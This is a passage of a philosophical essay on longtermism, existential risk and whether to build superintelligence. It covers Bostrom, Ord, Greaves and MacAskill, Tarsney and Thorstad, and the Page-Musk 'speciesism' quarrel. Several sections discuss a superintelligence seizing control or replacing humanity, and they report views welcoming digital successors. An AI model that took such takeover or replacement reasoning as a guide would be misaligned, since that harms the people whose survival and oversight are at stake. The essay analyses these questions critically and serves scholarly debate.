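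But some people now alive might survive that long, if medicine learned to halt ageing or if technology advanced very suddenly. Bostrom thinks no one should put the chance below about 1%, because forecasters have such a poor record. That record is a reason for humility, but it doesn't obviously justify a minimum of 1%, or any minimum. Even a 1% chance of living for billions of years in wonderful conditions could have an enormous expected value for that person, depending on whether well-being keeps growing with resources. Bostrom concedes that in today's world it mostly doesn't, since Bill Gates's well-being does not seem dramatically higher than that of many people of modest means. But Bostrom replies that future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, which people may not tire of in the same way.

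If so, a person-affecting utilitarian wants both humanity and the people alive today to survive, and these aims can conflict. Bostrom therefore says this person must weigh the risk of catastrophe against the certainty that people will keep dying of old age.

By a rough calculation, this cuts the delay that a one-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk would justify from ten million years to about 16 months. About 60 million of the world's some eight billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If a breakthrough would save everyone alive when it came, 0.75% of today's people would miss it for each year of delay, or about 1% for 16 months. Bostrom worked out a much more detailed version of this calculation in 2026.

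### Whether faster progress has lasting value

Bostrom assumes that settling space sooner is better, other things being equal. Ord tests this by plotting the value humanity produces each year, so that the area under the curve is the total value of the future. Bringing all progress forward by a year shifts the curve one year to the left. The effect on total value depends on what happens at the far end of the curve.

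If an asteroid or the dying sun will end humanity on a fixed date, advancing progress by a year replaces one year at today's level with an extra year at the final level, which may be much higher. If humanity's own inventions will end it, advancing progress also brings the end a year closer, so people lose a year at today's level and get nothing in return. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner, but misses a good song and hears nothing extra.

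This is a problem for the ordinary economic case for progress, and Ord points out that people who make that case rarely mention it. It is much less of a problem for Bostrom. Ord calculates that if the final years are ten times as good as the present, advancing progress is good in expectation as long as there is at least a 10% chance that the end date is fixed. Bostrom's supercluster would hold about ten trillion times as many people as the Earth does, so by the same reasoning a chance of one in ten trillion would be enough. An advance also adds value if it lasts only until civilisation reaches its full size and does not change the timing of the long decline as the stars burn out, and Ord notes that this is the kind of advance Bostrom has in mind.

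Even then, faster progress adds very little compared with safety. Bringing progress forward by a year gains about one year's worth of value, however long the future lasts, whereas the value of a better chance of survival grows with the length of the future. In Ord's example, humanity would last a million years, most of them at a high and steady level. A one-year advance would then be worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near future, and he thinks that improvement would be much easier to achieve. He concludes that faster progress could compete with risk reduction only through its side effects, such as defensive technologies that arrive before the weapons they defend against.

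### Whether delay makes the future safer

Bostrom summarizes what a utilitarian should do as "Minimize existential risk!" This maxim supports slowing down only if delay lowers the risk, and delay could raise it instead.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, distinguish two kinds of danger. State risk comes from living at a given level of technology, as a world with nuclear weapons runs some risk of nuclear war every year. Transition risk comes from inventing something new. If the danger is state risk and more advanced technology would eventually bring safety, faster progress means fewer years of exposure. Stopping progress would eventually be fatal, because even a small annual risk, repeated forever, makes catastrophe certain. Sending the world back to 1924 might make it safer for a while, but people would have to get through the nuclear standoffs again. Trammell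 and Aschenbrenner also expect richer societies to spend more on safety, which is a second way growth could lower the risk.

In one of their examples, the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year and rising, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. A sudden ten-year advance in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Under the formula above, this improvement is worth more than ten million years of delay if the future lasts a billion years, while the advance itself saves only ten years. So even when speed is the right policy, nearly all of its value comes from making humanity safer.

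Transition risk works differently. If each dangerous invention is like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, inventing things faster doesn't change the number of pulls; only stopping reduces it. If several risky inventions are more dangerous at once than one after another, speed can increase the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the overall effect of speed on transition risk as ambiguous. In a later version (2025), they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high. But the 2024 result concerns progress in all technologies together, and much of it assumes that governments respond sensibly to the dangers, so it doesn't show that one especially dangerous technology should come sooner.

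*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) puts the chance that faster science can reduce existential risk at about 50:50, and suggests treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals. That may be sensible for a funding agency, but it is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's arithmetic. In a billion-year future, gaining a year would outweigh the effect on risk only if the good and bad effects on risk cancelled out to within about one part in a billion. Someone who can't tell whether faster science raises or lowers the risk would do better to find out than to press ahead.

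### What this means for superintelligence

"Astronomical Waste" mentions a technological "singularity" as one reason why people alive today might live to see space settled, but it does not discuss whether anyone should build a superintelligence. Bostrom discussed whether engineers should speed up or slow down the development of such machines separately, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A reader who wants to apply "Astronomical Waste" to superintelligence has to supply the probabilities.

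McAleese (2022) explains in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delaying superintelligence gives safety researchers more time, but also prolongs the period in which humanity faces other dangers, such as engineered diseases, without a superintelligence's help. Delay therefore tends to lower the total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with all the others combined, and to raise it if the danger from AI is relatively low.

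Suppose the other dangers add up to 0.1% a year and a safe superintelligence would end them. Waiting ten years then adds about one percentage point of risk. Waiting is obviously right if the extra research cuts the risk from superintelligence from 50% to 10%, but a mistake if it cuts that risk only from 2% to 1.5%. The ten years of lost settlement hardly matter in either case. McAleese also warns that war could make AI more dangerous, and so could a "hardware overhang", a stock of powerful computers that builds up while development is on hold and allows a sudden leap when it resumes.

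The calculation also assumes that the delay ends. The forum post *Longtermists Should Worry About AI Not Being Developed* argues that a global pause would make permanent stagnation more likely, and that humanity has little practical hope of a vast future without advanced AI. Permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. A pause with a 1% chance of lasting forever would therefore have to reduce other existential risks by at least a percentage point to be worthwhile. It is fair to ask this of anyone proposing a pause, but a pause would have to survive every later change of government and every temptation to cheat for millions of years before it did as much harm as extinction. No human institution has lasted even a hundredth of that time.

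Bostrom's argument can therefore support building a superintelligence eventually, if a great future depends on one or if it would protect humanity from worse dangers. It does not support a developer who launches the machine knowing that a few more years of work would make it noticeably safer, and citing 10²⁹ lives a second to defend that decision reverses the paper's conclusion.

De Garis's Terrans would still object, since the calculation ignores whether the people at risk agree. Ord acknowledges that his framework measures only value and leaves out personal freedoms and unbreakable rules. Bostrom's argument has the same limit, because he addresses it to utilitarians and accepts that people with mixed ethical views might reach a different conclusion.

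## Strong longtermism and the claims of people alive now

Bostrom addressed his argument to utilitarians, so anyone who isn't one could set it aside. To reach everyone else, the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that on a wide range of moral views, effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important choices today. They call this claim strong longtermism. If it is true, a donor who buys mosquito nets for children in malarial regions is usually passing up something far more valuable. Greaves and MacAskill's best example of a more valuable option is work to make AI safer.

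Strong longtermism has a version about value and a version about duty. The version about value makes two claims about the most important decisions people face today:

- Any option that comes close to the best overall also comes close to the best for the far future.
- Any such option brings much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future.

The version about duty adds that people ought to choose such options. The far future begins about 100 years after the decision. A benefit is an improvement on wasting the money, judged by what the person choosing could know at the time. The decisions in question are how a society or a private donor spends money that could go to any cause, and which career a person chooses.

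*Against longtermism*, a 2020 critique of an earlier draft, describes the view as holding that people should ignore the next 100 to 1,000 years. But the 2021 thesis is only comparative, and Greaves and MacAskill deny that the benefits available in the near future are small. They also consider only ways of helping the far future that do no net harm in the near future, a restriction that matters a great deal for AI.

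### A hundred dollars for bed nets or for AI safety

Greaves and MacAskill start from how many lives the future could hold. "Digital life" here means conscious minds that run on computers.

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
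| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The expected number of lives also depends on how likely each scenario is, and the largest scenarios account for most of the total. A one-in-a-trillion chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way would by itself contribute 10²⁴ lives. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate and 10¹⁸ as a low one. They also give a "restricted" estimate of 10¹⁴, which ignores space settlement and digital minds.

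For the near future they take insecticide-treated bed nets as roughly the best that money can do. Nets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. The calculation for AI safety has more steps:

- Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction is 0.1% this century.
- Suppose $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes. That lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000.
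- $100 is a ten-millionth of $1 billion, so it lowers the risk by one in a trillion (10⁻¹²).
- Multiplying 10⁻¹² by the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives gives 100 lives.

On these assumptions, spending on AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as spending on bed nets. Spending $100 on AI safety saves a million lives on the low estimate of future lives and a trillion on the main estimate.

The arithmetic is correct, but the two sides of the comparison rest on very different evidence. Researchers have measured the effect of bed nets, but nobody has measured how much $1 billion would reduce the risk from AI, and Greaves and MacAskill openly rely on judgement for that figure. On their restricted estimate, $100 saves 0.00003 lives if spent on finding more asteroids and 0.02 if spent on preventing pandemics, both fewer than if spent on bed nets. AI is their only example that beats bed nets without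 counting space colonies or digital minds, and it also has the least evidence behind it.

A sceptic can reverse the result by changing the guesses. If the risk from AI is only 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of it, then $100 saves 0.001 lives. Greaves and MacAskill think it unreasonable to be that pessimistic about all the guesses at once, though they admit this is contentious.

Their claim is also about an additional dollar spent in 2021, when the only major foundation focused on AI risk spent less than $30 million a year on it. They aren't sure that strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney likewise conclude that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view.

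### Predicting a thousand years ahead

Greaves and MacAskill raise an example against their own view. People in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the far future might have backed the spread of Christianity, by force if necessary, and would not have thought to speed up the scientific revolution. Greaves and MacAskill answer that expected value already allows for ignorance, since people can assign some probability to "everything I haven't thought of". They think it would be too pessimistic to insist that safety research is no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

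Persson and Savulescu (2024) support that pessimism in *On the Prospects of Longtermism* by arguing that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them, so the accidental effects of a well-meant project are more likely to be bad than good. Safety research could, for example, make a dangerous system look ready for release. Their argument is a good reason to look for side effects, but it doesn't show that these usually outweigh the intended effects.

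Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* models the worry about prediction. In the model, a philanthropist can spend $1 million on public health, which buys about 10,000 years of healthy life, or on reducing existential risk, which raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney gets the second figure by supposing that all human labour for a thousand years could raise that chance by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys two trillionths of the labour.

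Even if the money makes the difference between survival and extinction, the difference may not last. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the philanthropist saved. Alternatively, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have taken its place. Let r be the yearly rate of such cancelling events. If humanity stays on Earth and enjoys 6 billion years of good life every year, the expected gain is roughly

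(2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹) / r = 0.00012 / r years of healthy life.

This exceeds 10,000 only if r is below about 0.000000012, or one event in 80 million years. Hardly anyone could be confident that r is that low. The requirement is much easier to meet if humanity starts to settle the stars a thousand years from now at a tenth of the speed of light, because the value at stake then grows with the volume of space people occupy. r then only needs to be below 0.000135, or about one event in 7,400 years.

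Tarsney deliberately chose numbers unfavorable to longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions about AI imply that $1 million lowers the risk by one in 100 million, which is half a million times Tarsney's figure (though over one century instead of ten). With that larger reduction, the case for longtermism would hold at a rate of up to 0.006 a year even if humanity never left Earth. The disagreement is therefore at least as much about what the money can do now as about how long the effects last.

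Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about the numbers. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of settling the stars, and a further one-in-a-thousand chance that cancelling events are as rare as one in a million years, reducing existential risk does at least 47 times as much expected good as public health. If there is also a one-in-a-million chance that the settlers surround stars with computers full of happy minds, the minimum rises to over a hundred billion times as much.

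So the difficulty of prediction doesn't defeat longtermism, as long as people are willing to maximise expected value however small the probabilities. But Tarsney is uneasy about this result because it may depend on a string of unlikely assumptions. One reviewer of the paper thought the probability of some of them might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney calls that overconfident, but no evidence could settle the matter.

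### Tiny chances of vast benefits

Suppose a rescuer can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, a thousand times more than the certain option. Yet a rescuer who takes it will almost certainly let 1,000 people die for nothing. Philosophers call the willingness to accept such gambles "fanaticism" if it holds however small the chance, provided the possible benefit is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill, who give this example, regard fanaticism as one of the most likely ways for their argument to fail.

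Greaves and MacAskill cite an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that rejecting fanaticism has implausible consequences. Roughly, it starts with saving 1,000 lives for certain, then swaps that for a 99% chance of saving a million, then for a 98.01% chance of saving a billion. Each swap gives up a hundredth of the remaining probability and multiplies the number of lives by a thousand. Every swap looks like an improvement, but after about 2,750 of them the chance of saving anyone is one in a trillion.

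Anyone who still prefers the original 1,000 lives has to say which swap was a mistake, or accept that a series of improvements can make things worse. If some swap was a mistake, a slightly better chance of winning matters more at that point than saving a thousand times as many people. The same is true even if each swap multiplies the lives by a trillion. Beckstead and Thomas also show that views of this kind make people's choices depend on parts of the world that the choices can't affect, such as how things are going in a distant galaxy.

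A simple rule of ignoring very small probabilities gives inconsistent results when applied to the AI calculation. Suppose people ignore any chance below one in a billion. A government that spends $1 billion on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, so its spending counts. But if ten million donors give $100 each, each donor has only a one-in-a-trillion chance, so none of their donations count, even though together they pay for the same work.

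For the government, the probability isn't especially small. Greaves and MacAskill point out that people sensibly wear a helmet for a 35-mile bicycle ride, which carries a risk of death of about one in a million. Fanaticism is a much bigger problem for the estimate of 10²⁴ lives, which can depend entirely on a one-in-a-trillion chance of filling the galaxy. Someone who ignores chances that small can still accept the comparison on the restricted estimate.

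### If the danger never passes

Even the restricted estimate contains a large assumption. Many longtermists think that existential risk is very high this century. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that higher risk often makes reducing it less important, although the opposite seems natural.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, forever. Humanity has an 80% chance of getting through this century, a 64% chance of getting through the next as well, and so on. The expected number of centuries that humanity survives is

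0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4.

If the risk of extinction per century is a constant r, humanity can expect to survive (1 − r) / r more centuries. A risk of 0.1% gives 999 centuries. The restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives assumes 10,000 centuries, which requires a constant risk of about 0.01% per century. That is very optimistic about human survival, even though the estimate is much smaller than the one that includes settling the Milky Way.

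Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, and leave later risks unchanged. The gain is worth only a tenth of one century, because survivors face the same danger in every later century. Cutting this century's risk from 2% to 1.8% is worth exactly as much, since the smaller reduction protects a longer future.

Thorstad shows that the obvious reply, that later centuries could be much better than this one, mainly helps people who think the risk is low. If the value of each century grows with the square of the time elapsed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century, while doing the same for a 0.2% risk is worth nearly 50,000 times as much.

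A better reply is that the danger will soon pass. Say the 20% risk lasts for this century and the next, and then falls to 0.1% for good. Cutting the present risk to 18% adds two percentage points to the chance of getting through this century. Survivors have an 80% chance of getting through the next one, and can then expect 999 more, so the gain is about

0.02 × 0.8 × 999 = 16 centuries.

That is 160 times as much as before, but only if the safe period comes soon. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the gain is worth only 0.4 centuries, because humanity probably won't reach safety whatever people do now.

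Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting a safe period unconvincing. Nations might learn to act together, but some already contain over 15% of the world's people, so cooperating would not give them thousands of times more reason to care about extinction. Colonies on Mars would protect humanity from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence or an engineered disease that travellers could carry. A richer world might spend more on safety, but the worst dangers come from new technology, and some safety technology is dangerous too. He leaves aside the possibility that AI would end the dangerous period, which is the possibility that matters most to anyone deciding whether to build AI.

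Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that three common mistakes inflate the value of preventing extinction. Writers confuse the risk over humanity's whole future with the risk in a single period, leave out the other dangers that survivors will face, and assume that the population will grow to whatever size its surroundings can support. The first mistake makes long-term safety look easier to achieve than it is. To give humanity even a one-in-a-million chance of lasting a billion years, a project would have to keep the average risk of extinction below about 1.4 in a million per century for ten million centuries.

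These corrections greatly reduce the stakes, but they don't always change what a donor should do. The table below assumes that there are ten billion lives per century, that about eight billion people are alive when a catastrophe strikes, and that each $1 billion spent prevents 1% of AI catastrophes.

| Use of $100 | Lives saved in the near future | Lives gained after 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
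| Bed nets | 0.025 | Not counted |
| AI safety: 0.1% AI risk this century, long future | 0.008 | 100 |
| AI safety: 0.1% AI risk this century, 20% total risk every century | 0.008 | 0.04 |
| AI safety: 10% AI risk this century, 20% total risk every century | 0.8 | 4 |

If the risk from AI is small and the total risk is large, AI safety is barely better than bed nets. But someone who thinks the total risk is 20% probably thinks AI accounts for a good part of it. If AI accounts for half, AI safety is much better than bed nets, even without counting anyone in the far future, so the donor doesn't need strong longtermism to justify the gift.

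### Duties to people alive now

An option can do more good and still be wrong, so Greaves and MacAskill need an argument that connects what is best to what people ought to do. They hold that a person ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small, and the option violates no serious side-constraint. A side-constraint forbids treating people in certain ways, such as torturing them, even to get a better result. They think that giving to AI safety meets all these conditions.

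One objection to strong longtermism is that it adds up small benefits to different people. With $4,000, a donor can expect to save a child from malaria, or can lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by four in 100 billion. The child stands to lose their life, while each future person would gain at most a minute improvement in their chances, though there may be trillions of such people. Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism conflicts with moral views that limit this kind of adding up, and traces the conflict to the principle that high stakes create a duty.

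Greaves and MacAskill answer that almost everyone accepts some adding up of small effects on many people. A Briton who joined the army in the Second World War made very little difference to any particular person's safety, and the same is true of someone who cuts their carbon emissions today. Yet people seem to have had a duty to fight, and many think they have a duty to emit less. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects all adding up, but Greaves and MacAskill concede that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people, which is what troubles their critics.

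People also have special obligations, to their children, to fellow citizens and perhaps to their own generation. On the restricted estimate, a donor would have to care 4,000 times as much about a living person as about a future one before bed nets came out ahead. Few people would say that future people matter so little. (A modest yearly discount on future well-being would defeat the argument too, as Greaves and MacAskill admit, but they join most moral philosophers in rejecting one.)

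Some obligations, though, can't simply be outweighed by the good that could be done elsewhere. A man who owes his neighbour $4,000 isn't entitled to send the money to AI researchers because it would do more good there. If rich countries owe poor ones compensation for past injustice, they can't cancel the debt by appealing to the vast number of people who might live in the future. The longtermist argument is most convincing for money a donor has already set aside for doing good. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that it is less clear how much of its whole budget a society should spend on the far future, but they think present societies are nowhere near the limit of what morality could demand.

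They also deny that their view would justify atrocities. Even if the French Revolution led to liberal democracy, they say, strong longtermism would not justify the guillotine, because the rule against killing innocent people is absolute or nearly so, and because France could have become a democracy without the Terror. This answer is reassuring, but it limits strong longtermism to creating a duty only where no serious side-constraint applies, however many future lives are at stake.

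Critics who take the person-affecting view don't count the happy lives that extinction would prevent. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a superintelligence that took over, unlike an asteroid, might well fill the galaxy with conscious beings. They argue that the future population would then be large with or without a takeover, and that safety work would make the lives in it better.

But this reply works only if the machines' civilisation contains beings that can feel. If it doesn't, an AI takeover counts as extinction in this debate. People who hold a strict person-affecting view can also reject the reply, because a takeover would produce entirely different individuals from those who would otherwise have lived. Greaves and MacAskill reject such strict views as implausible, and Parfit's example of the community that uses up its resources supports their judgment.

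A critic who accepts all these objections may still want to spend money on AI safety, because extinction would also kill everyone alive. On the assumptions in the table, with a 0.1% risk from AI, saving one living person this way costs about $12,500, three times as much as with bed nets. The costs are equal if the risk is about 0.3%. If it is 5%, the median answer in a survey of AI researchers that Greaves and MacAskill cite, saving a life this way costs $250.

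These prices depend heavily on the guess that $1 billion prevents 1% of catastrophes. If it prevents a hundredth as many, the $250 becomes $25,000 and bed nets win again. Bed nets also protect mainly young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. So concern for living people doesn't automatically favour AI safety, but it could do so on ordinary assumptions about risk. It is therefore a mistake to treat all spending on existential risk as money taken from the living for the benefit of imaginary descendants. (Whether talk of the far future distracts politicians from present harms is a separate question.)

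### What longtermists should want from superintelligence

Greaves and MacAskill recommend safety research and agreements between countries and companies, rather than building superintelligence faster. They fear that a superintelligence might seize control, or that an authoritarian leader might use one to rule forever. Either regime could settle the stars and last as long as civilisation does, so for a longtermist, a vast future full of intelligent machines may itself be a disaster.

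Greaves and MacAskill's argument also fits safety research much better than it fits a dangerous launch. It covers only options that do no net harm in the near future, and it creates a duty only when no serious side-constraint applies. Paying for research meets both conditions. Launching a machine that might kill everyone could easily fail both, so a developer who cites strong longtermism in favour of the launch would need a different argument.

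The best such argument, which Thorstad leaves aside, is that a superintelligence could end the dangerous period and so might extend the expected future from four centuries to hundreds of centuries. That would be an excellent reason to build it, and an equally good reason to make sure it works, since all of those centuries depend on it. As in McAleese's comparison, the case for hurrying depends on how large the dangers other than AI are. People who quote total risks as high as 20% a century usually attribute a large part of them to AI, and that part is no reason to build a superintelligence sooner. Thorstad adds that if technology is the main source of danger, slowing it down may be the main way to reduce the danger.

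Longtermists can also disagree about what they should try to protect. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that avoiding catastrophe isn't enough, because humanity could survive and still fall far short of what is possible. In the *Supplement* (2026) to the same essay series, he approximates the expected value of the future as S × F, where S is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century and F is how good the future will be if humanity avoids it.

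Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe (S) is 0.8 and the value of the future if we avoid it (F) is 0.1, where 1 is the best possible future. The expected value is 0.08. Removing every risk of catastrophe would raise it only to 0.1, whereas doubling F would raise it to 0.16. A longtermist who accepted these numbers would care more about who controls superintelligence, and what values it has, than about whether humanity survives its arrival. Delaying superintelligence would be worthwhile if people used the time to make better decisions about its control and values, even if the delay didn't reduce the risk of extinction.

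Tarsney cautions that the effects of reforming institutions or values may not last as long as those of preventing extinction, because later generations can undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if the present generation fails. Superintelligence could be the exception, since a machine that copies itself and never dies might preserve its makers' values for as long as civilisation lasts. If so, people can still change those values before the machine is launched, but perhaps not afterwards.

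## Larry Page, Elon Musk and the charge of speciesism

The beliefs of a superintelligence's makers matter if it could preserve their values for as long as civilisation lasts. Larry Page co-founded Google and was running it when it bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, in 2014. By several accounts, he thought digital life was the next step in cosmic evolution. He also called Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, a speciesist for worrying about what digital life might do to people. Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species.

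### Four accounts of one argument

The physicist Max Tegmark gives the fullest eyewitness account in *Life 3.0* (2017). On 18 July 2015 Musk and his then wife gave a party in Napa Valley, California. Over dinner, Page told Tegmark that the question of whether machines would be conscious was a red herring. After cocktails, Page and Musk began a long argument about AI while a growing circle of guests listened.

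Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome was almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. He thought that life should spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form. He worried mainly that "AI paranoia" would delay this future or lead to a military takeover of AI. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page accused him of being "specieist", which Tegmark explains as treating life forms as inferior just because they are made of silicon rather than carbon.

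*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) gave a later version, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 80 people, two of whom had been at the party. Musk gave his own version in the *Complaint* (2024) that began his first lawsuit against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in a California state court. He gave another under oath in April 2026, at the trial of a separate federal lawsuit, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026).

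| Account | Date of the argument | What Page reportedly thought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tegmark | July 2015 | If digital minds are free, the outcome is almost certain to be good |
| Metz and colleagues | July 2015 | Humans will merge with machines, many kinds of intelligence will compete, and the best will win |
| Musk's *Complaint* | 2013 | If AI replaced humans, that would be "the next stage of evolution" |
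| Musk's testimony | 2015 | If AI wiped out all humans, that would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives" |

*Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) gives the 2015 date for the testimony. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, puts the argument at a birthday party in 2013, according to Fortune (2023). Musk and Page may well have argued more than once, since Musk says he often raised the subject with him.

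The difference in wording matters more than the difference in dates. In Tegmark's account, Page predicts that things will go well, while in Musk's testimony he doesn't mind if everyone dies. A person could easily hold the first view and be horrified by the second.

Tegmark's version deserves the most weight because he was there, published it within about two years, and writes warmly about Page. He did have a connection to Musk, who in January 2015 had pledged money for safety research at a conference that Tegmark's Future of Life Institute organised. But Musk had far more at stake when he testified. He was seeking more than $150 billion in damages, and his AI company, xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, had joined him as a plaintiff in the federal suit's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025).

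Page does not seem to have given his side in public. In 2014 he praised Musk's plan to go to Mars "to back up humanity" and called it "a worthy goal". That seems at odds with indifference to human extinction, though he was talking about rockets, not AI.

### What the quarrel caused

Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because Page called him a speciesist. He said he had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and concluded that it would be an open-source non-profit.

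The insult can't be the whole explanation, because Musk was worried about AI well before the party in Napa. According to his *Complaint*, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, warned him of the dangers when they met in 2012. At the end of 2013 Musk learned that Google planned to buy DeepMind. He and the PayPal co-founder Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to buy it first, but failed. During that effort, Musk told Hassabis that Page should not control the future of AI. The quarrel might have prompted the bid if it took place in 2013. A quarrel in July 2015 would have come too late for that, but it could still have pushed Musk towards OpenAI, which its founders incorporated that December.

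Musk testified that he came up with the idea for OpenAI, but his *Complaint* describes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, approaching him in 2015 with a proposal for a non-profit laboratory that would try to catch up with Google. It also raises a commercial concern, that Google would be nearly impossible to compete with if it had human-level AI. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* describes fear of Hassabis as a huge theme in the emails and texts that the lawsuit made public.

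OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk mainly wanted control. William Savitt, their lead lawyer, told the jury that Musk had tried to merge OpenAI with Tesla and had wanted to own more than half of a for-profit version (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman*, 2026). Savitt argued that Musk cared less about OpenAI's non-profit status than about beating Google in the AI race. Altman testified that Musk wanted control to pass to his children after his death (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*). Under cross-examination, Musk acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, although he had argued that AI is safe only in the hands of people who aren't trying to make money from it (Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*).

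Altman and Savitt were interested parties too, and none of this shows that Musk's fear was insincere. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone and trusts himself more than he trusts Page has a good reason to want control of it. But wanting to win would also explain the same facts, and the quarrel with Page is a much better motive to present to a jury.

The friendship itself may have ended over a hire rather than the argument about speciesism. Musk testified that Page refused to speak to him again after Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's best researchers, to OpenAI. Fortune also attributes the break to the hiring.

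The trial did not settle these questions, and the jury was not asked to decide what Page said at a party. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, after a three-year time limit had run out, and did not rule on the merits of his complaint, including whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose (Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The nine jurors were unanimous and took less than two hours. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims (WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW.

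### Equal weight for equal interests

Page's accusation is worth examining whatever his exact words were, because other people who welcome digital successors make it too.

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970. *Science and Speciesism* reproduces a passage in which he argued that if it is wrong to make innocent humans suffer, it is only logical to regard it as wrong to make innocent members of other species suffer. The philosopher Peter Singer turned this into the best-known argument against speciesism.

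In *All Animals are Equal*, Singer starts from equality among humans. People differ in intelligence, strength and moral capacity, so if equality depended on those facts, it would be false. Singer concludes that equality is a rule about how to treat people (Bonnie Steinbock quotes the passage in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*). The rule is to give equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them, and Singer sees no reason to limit it to humans. On this view, equally intense pain is no less bad just because a pig feels it instead of a person. The rule doesn't require identical treatment, since a dog has no interest in voting.

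The rule applies easily to AI. If a machine can suffer, its suffering counts as much as the same amount of human suffering, even though the machine is made of silicon. On Singer's view, a machine that feels nothing has no interests to weigh, so preferring a person to it is not speciesist.

This is awkward for Page, who reportedly called machine consciousness a red herring. Tegmark agrees that consciousness is irrelevant to whether AI is dangerous, because a driverless car can run someone over whether or not it feels anything. But consciousness is essential to the charge of speciesism. Page can't set the question aside and still accuse Musk of neglecting the machines' interests. (Whether AI could have experiences comes up again with Daniel Faggella's proposal.)

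Now suppose the machines are conscious. A town has enough electricity to run either a hospital or a computer that hosts a thousand digital minds. If cutting the power only pauses those minds until next week, they lose much less than the patients who would die, so equal consideration favours the hospital. If cutting the power would erase all thousand, and they want to live as much as the patients do, equal consideration may favour the computer. Many people would find that hard to accept. But the patients' interests would still count in full. The patients would lose only because more is at stake on the other side, as could also happen if the town had to choose between two hospitals.

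Musk asked about a different future, in which machines kill everyone. About eight billion people have a very strong interest in preventing that. To outweigh it, a defender of the machines would have to show that the machines had equally strong interests that they could satisfy only by killing people. Giving equal weight to human and machine interests doesn't justify letting humans die merely because machines would survive. Musk's objection doesn't require a preference for humans either, since people can object to being murdered without being prejudiced against the murderer's species.

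Page could reply that killing or displacing humans would make room for far more digital minds with much better lives. But this is the argument from quantity, which depends on the impersonal view, because minds that nobody has created yet have no interests for Musk to neglect. A person can reject speciesism completely without accepting that view.

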